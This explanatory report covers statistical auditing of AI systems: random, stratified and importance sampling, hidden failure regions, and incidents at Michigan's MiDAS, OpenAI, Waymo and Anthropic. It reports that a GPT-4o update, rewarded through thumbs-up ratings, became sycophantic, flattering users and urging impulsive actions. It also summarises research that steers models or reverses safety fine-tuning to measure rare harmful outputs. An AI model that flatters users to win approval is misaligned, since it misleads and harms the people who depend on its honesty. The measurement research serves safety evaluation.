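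A federal judge recounts in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich. 2021) that Stephen Geskey, the head of the policy unit, had advised against the rules for finding fraud and testified that his advice "went unheeded". Clayton Tierney, who led the project, testified that he and Geskey had looked into a claim that the agency tended to treat all overpayments as fraud and had not found it to be true. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said that the system "did what we thought it was to do". After staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, when the system had been running for 22 months.

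By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in a class action (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### An update that users liked

Unlike the Michigan agency, OpenAI tested its system on a sample of real use before releasing it widely. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing people over honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

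OpenAI builds such an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. One of the changes in this update rewarded the model for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The combined model then generally did well in offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared ratings and usage, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI's deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and launch, and later said this was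 "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would not have changed the decision. The test sampled real users and real conversations, as an auditor would want, but it measured whether people liked the answers. If people like flattery, more ratings will only show that preference more precisely. The company had also used the same kind of rating in training, so the test favoured the behaviour that training had encouraged. The testers had far fewer conversations, but they came closer to noticing the problem because they were judging how the model behaved.

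OpenAI watched the new model over the following two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for about three days before the first correction and about five before the old version was fully back.

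This was fast by Michigan's standards, but the exposure was much larger. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Even one conversation per person per week would be about 70 million conversations a day. OpenAI did not say what share of the answers was sycophantic, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many errors the delay allowed. The explanation of the cause also comes from OpenAI, although it is unflattering to the company.

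OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and sometimes offer new versions first to users who volunteer. A volunteer trial exposes fewer people while reviewers look for faults. If 1% of users had received the April update first, the same five days would have affected about a hundredth as many people. But the A/B test was already a small trial of this kind, and the flaw got through because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

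## Why can a large sample miss a flaw in a narrow kind of input?

A random sample contains each kind of input roughly in proportion to how often it occurs, so it may hold few examples of a rare kind, or none. If a model fails only on that kind, an auditor can check hundreds of outputs without seeing the flaw. The sample's estimate of the overall error rate is still sound, but that rate can be low even when the rate on a small set of inputs is very high.

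### The chance of finding an error

A failure region is the set of inputs on which a system goes wrong. Suppose the region receives a share w of all inputs, and the system errs on a fraction r of those. The region then adds w × r to the overall error rate, and n random checks find at least one of its errors with probability

1 − (1 − wr)ⁿ.

If a customer-service model gives wrong answers to half of all questions about one rarely used type of contract, and one question in 1,000 is about that contract, these errors add 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 300 answers has only a 14% chance of including one of the errors, and 74% of such samples don't contain a single question about the contract. For a 95% chance of catching an error, the auditor needs about 6,000 random checks. If the auditor instead checks the answers to ten questions about the contract, the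 chance is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

| Share of inputs in the region, w | Failure rate inside it, r | Added to the overall error rate | Chance that 300 random checks find an error | Random checks for a 95% chance | Checks inside the region for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | over 99.9% | 119 | 5 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 77.8% | 598 | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 13.9% | 5,990 | 59 |
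| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 25.9% | 2,995 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 13.9% | 5,990 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% | 1.5% | about 59,900 | 59 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% | 1.5% | about 59,900 | 5 |

The chance that a random sample of a given size includes a failure from the region depends only on wr, the region's share of inputs times its failure rate. A flaw in a region ten times as large that fails a tenth as often is therefore equally hard to find. If the sample is drawn only from inside the region, the chance depends only on r.

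An auditor who finds one error may also fail to recognise the flaw behind it. If the model makes ordinary errors 1% of the time, 300 checks will contain about three of them, and a wrong answer about the contract would look like a fourth. An auditor might suspect a pattern after seeing three errors of the same kind, but would need about 12,600 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing three. Each flawed region is also harder to notice when there are many of them. With 100 regions like this one, the overall error rate would be 5% and a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors, but on average only one region would appear more than once, so the errors would seem mostly unrelated.

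### What a low overall rate leaves open

By the rule of three, 300 checks with no errors put the overall error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The same checks limit the failure rate on one kind of input to about 3/(n × w), where n is the number of checks and w is that kind's share of all inputs. For a kind that makes up 5% of inputs, the limit is 20%. For a kind that makes up 1% or less, there is no limit, and the model could fail on it every time.

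The overall error rate is an average over all inputs, but each user brings only a few kinds of input. If the model in the example answers 100,000 questions a day and makes ordinary errors 1% of the time, errors on the contract raise the overall rate to about 1.05%. Almost nobody would notice the change except the customers with that contract, who get a wrong answer half the time.

An organisation can calculate separate rates if it records which category each input belongs to, as the auditors of the clinical-notes pipeline did. Cases are harder when nobody has recorded the category that matters.

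### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The data contain subsets that nobody has labelled, and a model may do much worse on them than it does overall. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a single score for the label averages over them.

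One example was a model that finds hip fractures in X-rays. It detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures in a test set. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The model had detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone. It missed about 12 fractures, and about four of them were subtle, so subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the misses.

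A second example concerned pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the cases a common model had missed and noticed that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The team then sorted every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

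| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 |

The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. The overall figure closely matched an earlier published result, so repeating the standard test would not have revealed the problem. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the same problem elsewhere, because serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease.

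They tried three ways of finding such subsets. Experts can list and label the subsets in advance, but they will leave out any they didn't think of. An auditor can read the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did, but may not recognise one, especially in a rare subset. The third way is to have an algorithm group the cases by how similarly the model represents them, and then compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method hardly separated the images showing metal hardware, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

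*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the patient and scan details that developers have on record. Grouping images by the model's measure of their similarity also has a weakness, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant features of an image, such as small differences in how a hospital took it. If one of those features causes errors anyway, the similarity measure may not separate the affected images.

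### Searching for clusters of failures in language models

A language model accepts almost any text, so an auditor can't list all the kinds of input in advance. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the kinds on which a model fails. The program starts from questions in an existing benchmark and has another language model write new ones, using web search and code to help establish the correct answers. Some steps ask for a question on a topic unlike those already covered, while others slightly vary an earlier question to see whether the model also fails on similar ones.

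To decide which earlier question to build on, the program gives each one a score:

E/N + β × √(ln M / N).

N is the number of follow-up questions the program has written from that question, E is how many of those the tested model got wrong, and M is the corresponding number for the question one step back in the search. The first term favours questions whose follow-ups often cause errors, the second favours questions the program has rarely tried, and β sets the balance between them. The program then groups errors with similar questions and similar mistakes. A language model compares some of the failures with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, then describes what each group has in common.

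Huang and colleagues compared the failures found by the search with failures on the original benchmarks for four models. The benchmark failures fell into two to six clusters per model, averaging 25 to 114 failures each. The search failures fell into 10 to 19 clusters per model, averaging 11 to 14 failures each. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and grouped them again, few clusters contained failures from both. So the benchmarks had missed many of the weaknesses that the search found.

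For the five models with reported figures, the grouping step left between 32% and 51% of failures outside any cluster. The 12 tested models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, but these rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program was looking for questions they would get wrong. A search like this can show that a failure region exists and suggest how high r is. To learn w, an organisation has to find out how much of its own traffic falls inside the region.

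Huang and colleagues also compared older and newer models from OpenAI and Mistral. The newer models' failures formed fewer, tighter clusters in specialised topics, such as hyperfine splitting (small differences between an atom's energy levels). If this also holds in ordinary use, a random sample is less likely to find the flaws that remain in a better model.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In 2025 its cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

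Waymo's cars already had features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the software, so the recall form lists the share with the defect as 100%, but almost all of their driving would still have looked normal.

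Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In October the company noticed that its cars were passing buses more often, and its engineers traced the cause. By then a media report had also described a car in Atlanta that, on 22 September, stopped and then drove around a school bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The two accounts may describe the same event, although they differ on whether the car stopped.

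Waymo corrected the software in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board decided on a recall, and the company filed the form on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations caused by the flaw, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

The regulator put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so there was roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. An auditor reviewing randomly chosen miles would have needed about 3.6 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing one of these violations. Reviewing only encounters with school buses would have been far quicker. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that the fleet handled thousands of such encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the number was 3,000, about one encounter in 1,800 led to a citation, and reviewing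 5,400 encounters, less than two weeks' worth, would have given the same 95% chance.

Ten encounters with stopped school buses would almost certainly not have been enough to reveal the flaw, because the car failed only when it also wrongly judged that it was blocking someone. This estimate is rough, since citations count only the violations that somebody caught. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a proper failure rate.

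Much of the outside evidence came from cameras that recorded only the rare situation. Austin's school district had fitted cameras to all its buses in 2016 to record drivers who passed them illegally. The cameras recorded Waymo cars doing this 19 times between the first week of the school year and the recall, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the flaw, so some of the violations may have had other causes.

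The violations continued after the correction. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported the district's complaint that five of the 19 came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the new software. But by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

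In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Later recalls also concerned unusual situations. One in May 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). NHTSA lists another for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*,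 2026). The fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by then (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Waymo's overall record may still be excellent. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

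### When rarity offsets severity

An organisation might reasonably reply that a flaw adding 0.05% to the error rate deserves little attention, and that it should fix common errors first. Whether this is right depends on what the errors cost. Let e be the rate of ordinary errors, and suppose that an error in the region costs k times as much as an ordinary one. The region does more damage than all the ordinary errors together if

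w × r × k > e.

In the contract example, with ordinary errors at 1%, wrong answers about the contract cost more in total than all the other errors when k, the cost of a contract error relative to an ordinary one, is above 20. If an ordinary error costs $5 in staff time and a contract error costs $20, the contract errors add a fifth to the total cost of the others. If a contract error costs $1,000, they cost ten times as much as all the others combined.

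Whether a random search is worth the money also depends on how many questions the model answers. At $2 a check, 6,000 random checks cost $12,000. If the model answers 1,000 questions a day, the region produces one error every two days. At $20 each, these errors cost about $3,650 a year, so the search would take more than three years to pay for itself, even if it led to a complete fix. At 100,000 questions a day, the errors cost $1,000 a day and the search would pay for itself in 12 days. An auditor who already suspects the contract can test it with ten checks for $20, which is worth doing at either volume.

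This calculation treats the harm from an error as unrelated to how rare the error is, but in medicine rarer errors are often more harmful. It also assumes that w stays the same. Few school buses run in July, so a sample of summer driving would have made the buses seem unimportant. People can also seek out the inputs that a model gets wrong. If a model wrongly approves one unusual kind of refund request, a fraudster who discovers this will send only requests of that kind.

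The argument from rarity has some merit in Waymo's case, because human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, compared with Waymo's 19 violations, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the incident of 12 January. These figures don't show which group was worse, because they don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered. But human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, a school district official told The Texas Tribune (2026), while Waymo's cars kept committing the same violation. The cars all ran the same software, so a ticket for one car had no effect until the company changed the software for all of them.

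The lack of collisions in the 12 cited events is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the events were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision risk of up to 22% per event, at 95% confidence. The true risk was probably much lower, because the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on the recall.

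## Can an audit look where errors are most likely and still estimate the overall rate?

An auditor can check risky outputs more often than others and still estimate the overall error rate correctly. Every output must have a known chance of selection above zero, and the calculation must give less weight to outputs the auditor was more likely to pick. The errors don't have to be independent, because only the selection is random. The method fails for outputs that had no chance of selection and, in practice, for those that had very little.

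### Sampling each group separately

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the lot into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Choi and colleagues did this, grouping test questions by the model's stated confidence. An organisation could group answers by topic, language or length, as long as each answer belongs to exactly one group.

Suppose a customer-service model gave 100,000 answers last month. Of these, 10,000 concerned refunds and 20% of them were wrong, while only 0.5% of the other 90,000 were. The overall error rate is 2.45%, which the auditor doesn't know. To estimate it, the auditor multiplies the error rate found in each group by W, the group's share of the lot, and adds the results. With n checks in a group whose true error rate is p, the variance of this estimate is

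sum over groups of W² × p(1 − p) / n.

The table compares ways to divide 400 checks.

| Division of 400 checks | Refund answers checked | Other answers checked | Standard error of the estimate | Average share of the sample that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 40 | about 360 | 0.77 points | 2.45% |
| In proportion to group size | 40 | 360 | 0.72 points | 2.45% |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.53 points | 10.25% |
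| By size and variability | 155 | 245 | 0.52 points | 8.06% |
| Mostly refunds | 360 | 40 | 1.03 points | 18.05% |

The fourth row is the best possible division of checks among the groups. One more check in a group lowers the variance by about W² × p(1 − p) / n², and the best division makes this reduction equal in every group. The number of checks in a group should therefore be proportional to its size times its variability, W × √(p(1 − p)). A plain random sample would need about 890 checks to be as precise as this division.

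To apply this rule, the auditor has to guess the error rates from past audits or a small first sample. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the equal division is nearly as precise here. Concentrating too heavily on refunds gives a less precise estimate than not targeting at all, because 40 checks are too few to measure the error rate well in the other 90% of the lot.

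Dividing checks in proportion to group size can also leave a small group with none. If 100 of the 100,000 answers concern one contract, their share of 400 checks is 0.4. A minimum of ten checks per group avoids this. If half the answers about the contract are wrong, the ten checks will find about five errors. Each checked answer represents ten answers about the contract, so these errors add about 0.05 percentage points to the estimated overall error rate, which matches the contract's true contribution.

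### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same estimate can be written in terms of single outputs. If π is an output's chance of entering the sample, then

estimated errors in the lot = sum over wrong outputs in the sample of 1/π.

An audit can sample more heavily where errors are most likely and still estimate the overall rate by using inverse-probability weighting. A wrong output that had probability π of being sampled counts as 1/π errors if it is sampled, so on average each wrong output in the lot contributes exactly one error to the estimated total.

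With 200 checks in each group, a refund answer has a 1 in 50 chance of being checked and any other answer a 1 in 450 chance. A typical sample contains 40 wrong refund answers and one other wrong answer. Weighting each error by the number of answers it represents gives an estimate of 40 × 50 + 1 × 450 = 2,450 errors, or 2.45% of the lot. An auditor who forgets the weights would report 41 errors in 400 checks, or 10.25%, more than four times the true rate.

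A sample that favours difficult cases can give a different figure from a representative one. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to mark responses that made an unsupported claim about them. Another language model then rated samples of the responses, and Crayton calculated the scorer's precision, the share of its marks that this rater confirmed. For responses that followed a neutral request to reconsider, precision was 0.667 in 81 cases from a sample that deliberately favoured difficult responses, and 0.958 (23 of 24 marks) in a representative sample.

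Precision was higher in the representative sample under all six types of prompt, by between 0.07 and 0.33. The samples were small, so the intervals were wide and often overlapped, and the rater was a model. Still, the scorer clearly did worse on the difficult cases, detecting 66% of the unsupported claims in the difficult sample and 97% in the representative one.

Precision also depends on how common such claims are. A scorer that flags 90% of the responses containing such a claim and 10% of the others has a precision of 0.9 if half of all responses contain one, but 0.5 if one in ten does.

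Crayton did not use weights to correct the difficult sample, because that sample was meant to find failures. The paper advises researchers to draw a separate sample for estimation and to record each case's probability of inclusion. An auditor who picks outputs because they look suspicious has no such probabilities, so the errors found can help fix the system but can't be used to estimate its error rate.

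### Learning where failures concentrate

Importance sampling gives each input its own chance of selection, instead of one chance for a whole group. Let P be the probability of an input in the population of interest and Q the probability with which the auditor draws it. After n draws,

estimated error rate = (1/n) × sum over wrong outputs drawn of P/Q.

An input that the auditor draws ten times as often as it occurs therefore counts a tenth as much. If each input either always fails or never does, the ideal Q draws only the failing inputs, in proportion to P. Every draw then finds an error with the same weight, so the estimate has no variance. Using this Q requires already knowing which inputs fail, but an auditor can try to learn an approximation.

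In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked where errors were most likely and still estimated the overall error rate, for language models that solve school maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. To measure that failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a plain random sample needs about ten million problems.

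They turned nine problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a version several times and failed it if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

Often, most of a model's failures on a question template occurred with a single value. One template asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss's failures on it occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a harvest problem, 81% of Gemini's failures occurred when the field had an area of 35. On a drink recipe problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, often because the model assumed an irrelevant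 conversion from cups to teaspoons.

The program that finds these values uses the cross-entropy method. It starts by giving every possible value of a blank the same probability. In each of ten rounds, it draws a batch of versions, keeps the failures and weights each one by P/Q. It then moves each value's probability a tenth of the way towards the weighted share of failures that contain that value. The fraction 2/7 is one of 31 possible fractions, so its probability starts at 3.2%. If its weighted share is 82% in every round, its probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten. Finally, the program mixes in a fixed share of uniform draws.

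The reduction in sample size depended strongly on how concentrated the failures were. The table gives the estimated failure rate and the factor by which the method reduced the number of problems needed, compared with uniform sampling, for an interval of the same width. Each column is for a different number of answers per majority vote.

| Model and problem | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
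| Gemini, harvest | 0.87%, 1.1 times | 0.13%, 2.8 times | 0.095%, 156 times |
| Qwen, fish and remoras | 0.15%, 3.7 times | 0.09%, 6.5 times | 0.061%, 16 times |
| Gemini, popcorn | 5.5%, 1.1 times | 3.4%, 1.0 times | 2.6%, 1.0 times |

Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the inputs on which the model fails consistently, which are easier to target. When failures remain spread out, as on the popcorn problem, targeting saves nothing. The 156-fold saving was exceptional. The median saving over the 17 combinations of model and template was 4.6-fold when a tenth of the draws were uniform and each model used its largest vote.

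### How the researchers checked the intervals

For each setting, Kim, Gu and colleagues drew 100 separate samples and calculated a 99% interval from each. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.58 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the weighted results divided by the square root of the sample size. They compared these intervals with a reference rate from a billion uniform draws, and reported savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained that rate.

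This check is useful, but it makes the savings look better than an auditor could expect. The researchers used the reference rate to exclude settings with unreliable intervals, then reported the most efficient of the rest. An auditor who doesn't know the true rate can't do either. A hundred intervals are also too few to test a 99% claim strictly, since intervals that contain the true rate only 97% of the time would pass about 42% of the time. The draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per version, so the check doesn't cover variation that fresh answers might add.

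Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate the researchers could measure was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000, rather than one in 100,000. Ten of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures when the vote was among eight answers. The program cannot learn where failures concentrate if it never finds one, so the researchers could give only an upper bound for those combinations.

Their estimates are also for inputs drawn uniformly from a template. For an organisation, P should be the mix of inputs its system receives, which the organisation can take from its own records.

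Importance sampling can also measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. To reduce the sampling needed, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. With 1,000 weighted answers per request, most estimates agreed closely with direct counts from 10,000 answers.

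### Extrapolating to failures too rare to count

Weighting corrects for how the auditor drew the sample. Some newer methods instead measure failures where they are common and extrapolate the trend to where they are rare, so their estimates also depend on the trend holding there.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) estimates how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviour by extrapolating from mixtures of the model and a less safe variant. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) develops a related method that needs only one batch of labelled answers. Its main example is a model that should write code to compare two secret tokens without revealing anything through the time the comparison takes. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test. Safety fine-tuning, further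 training to suppress such behaviour, had made this failure very rare.

The method reverses the fine-tuning. At each step of an answer, it compares the next-word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, then shifts the original's away from the fine-tuned model's by an adjustable amount, α. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the original, and higher values usually make the failure more common. The researchers use a scan that needs no labels to estimate the range of α over which the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a straight line. They then draw and label one batch of 1,024 answers at the upper end of that range. In the example, this was α = 4.5, and 124 answers (12%) were failures.

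One batch also gives the slope of the line, s. For each failed answer, the method calculates how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with α, and s is the average. The estimated failure rate at another point β is then

rate at β = rate at α × exp(s × (β − α)).

If the slope were 1.5, for example, a 12% rate at α = 4.5 would imply a rate of about 0.014% for the original model and about 0.003% for the fine-tuned one.

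Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The direct counts used many more answers, but some still included as few as five failures, so they were uncertain too. All 41 estimates concerned short pieces of code from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B. The method requires the probabilities from both models, so a customer who sees only a model's answers cannot use it.

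In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated across requests instead. They measured the probability p of a harmful answer to each request in a test set and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one. Extending the line forecasts the highest p in a much larger set of requests.

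Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 requests, p is 0.01% for the request at the top 1% mark and 1% for the request at the top 0.1% mark. Between those marks, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, p will be 10% for the worst request in 10,000 and 32% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues wrote prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all settings, 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured risk as the calculated probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per request and counted the harmful ones. They correctly predicted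 in 75% of cases whether the worst request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

These forecasts are for the worst request, though the researchers also combined the probabilities to predict the chance of at least one harmful answer in a given number of requests. They assumed that later requests would resemble the test set and did not study what happens if users change what they ask.

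### What a targeted search can miss

An estimate can look precise because the audit checked very few items in part of the lot. In the refund example, suppose the auditor spends 360 checks on refunds and 40 on everything else. In 82% of such audits, none of the 40 is wrong. The weighted estimate is then about 2.0%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%, which is much narrower than a plain random sample would give and excludes the true rate of 2.45%. The interval is too narrow because the formula treats a group with no observed errors as having no uncertainty. By the rule of three, 40 clean checks are consistent with an error rate of up to 7.5% among the non-refund items, which make up 90% of the lot.

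Reichherzer and colleagues found a more extreme case. On one coding task, direct sampling had found 21 failures, a rate of 0.012%. The amplified model also failed, but it wrote none of the same faulty programs. The weighted estimate was about 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was a fiftieth of the directly measured rate. Extrapolation came within a factor of 1.3 on this task because it used only the slope of the failures it had found. But it was not always better, and on other tasks it was about eight times too low and five times too high. The researchers knew that the weighted sample had missed the important failures only because they had the direct count, which an auditor wouldn't have.

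Forecasts from the highest scores have the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones's method on prompts from real chatbot users that WildChat, a public collection, marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, and about 60 times too low in one example that they chose to illustrate a large error. They explain that if a rare kind of input behaves differently from common ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can predict it. Their remedy is to train the model until the forecasts become accurate, but an auditor who can't change the model can't do this.

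Keeping some purely random checks reduces the danger. Suppose the model always gets one kind of input wrong, and that kind makes up one input in 1,000, but each draw in a targeted search has only a one in a million chance of selecting it. The table compares three audits of 4,000 checks.

| | All checks targeted | One check in ten random | All checks random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the audit finds any of these errors | 0.4% | 33% | 98% |
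| What each such error adds to the estimate | 25 points | 0.25 points | 0.025 points |

In all three audits, these errors add the correct 0.1 points to the estimate on average. But the fully targeted audit misses them 99.6% of the time and greatly overestimates them the rest of the time. If a share λ of the checks is random, every input keeps at least λ times its normal chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. Kim, Gu and colleagues therefore kept between 10% and 50% of their draws uniform. For Gemini's harvest problem, raising the share from 10% to 50% cut the saving from 156 times to 83. For most other problems it made little difference.

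The random checks also put an upper limit on how much the search could have missed. If 400 of them reveal no kinds of error beyond those the search found, then at 95% confidence the kinds it missed affect less than 0.75% of outputs in total. The search could still have missed the kind that affects one input in 1,000.

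## What happens when the system changes between audits?

A random sample of March's outputs supports a conclusion about March. To apply that conclusion to April, an auditor must assume that four things stay similar: the model, the serving system (the hardware and software that run the model), the instructions the model receives, and the inputs that users send. If one of them changes, April's error rate can differ from March's by any amount, however many of March's outputs the auditor checked. The most obvious change is an update to the model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Two incidents with Anthropic's Claude models show that quality can also fall while the model stays the same.

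### Three faults in the serving system

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults that overlapped in time.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Some servers chose words that made no sense in context, such as Thai words in an English answer | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
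| New code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that accepted very long inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Because the routing was "sticky", a wrong server that had answered a user's request was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so the bad answers clustered on particular users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

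Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults didn't reach either platform. An audit of answers from Bedrock would therefore have been a poor guide to the answers from Anthropic's own service, although both sold the same model.

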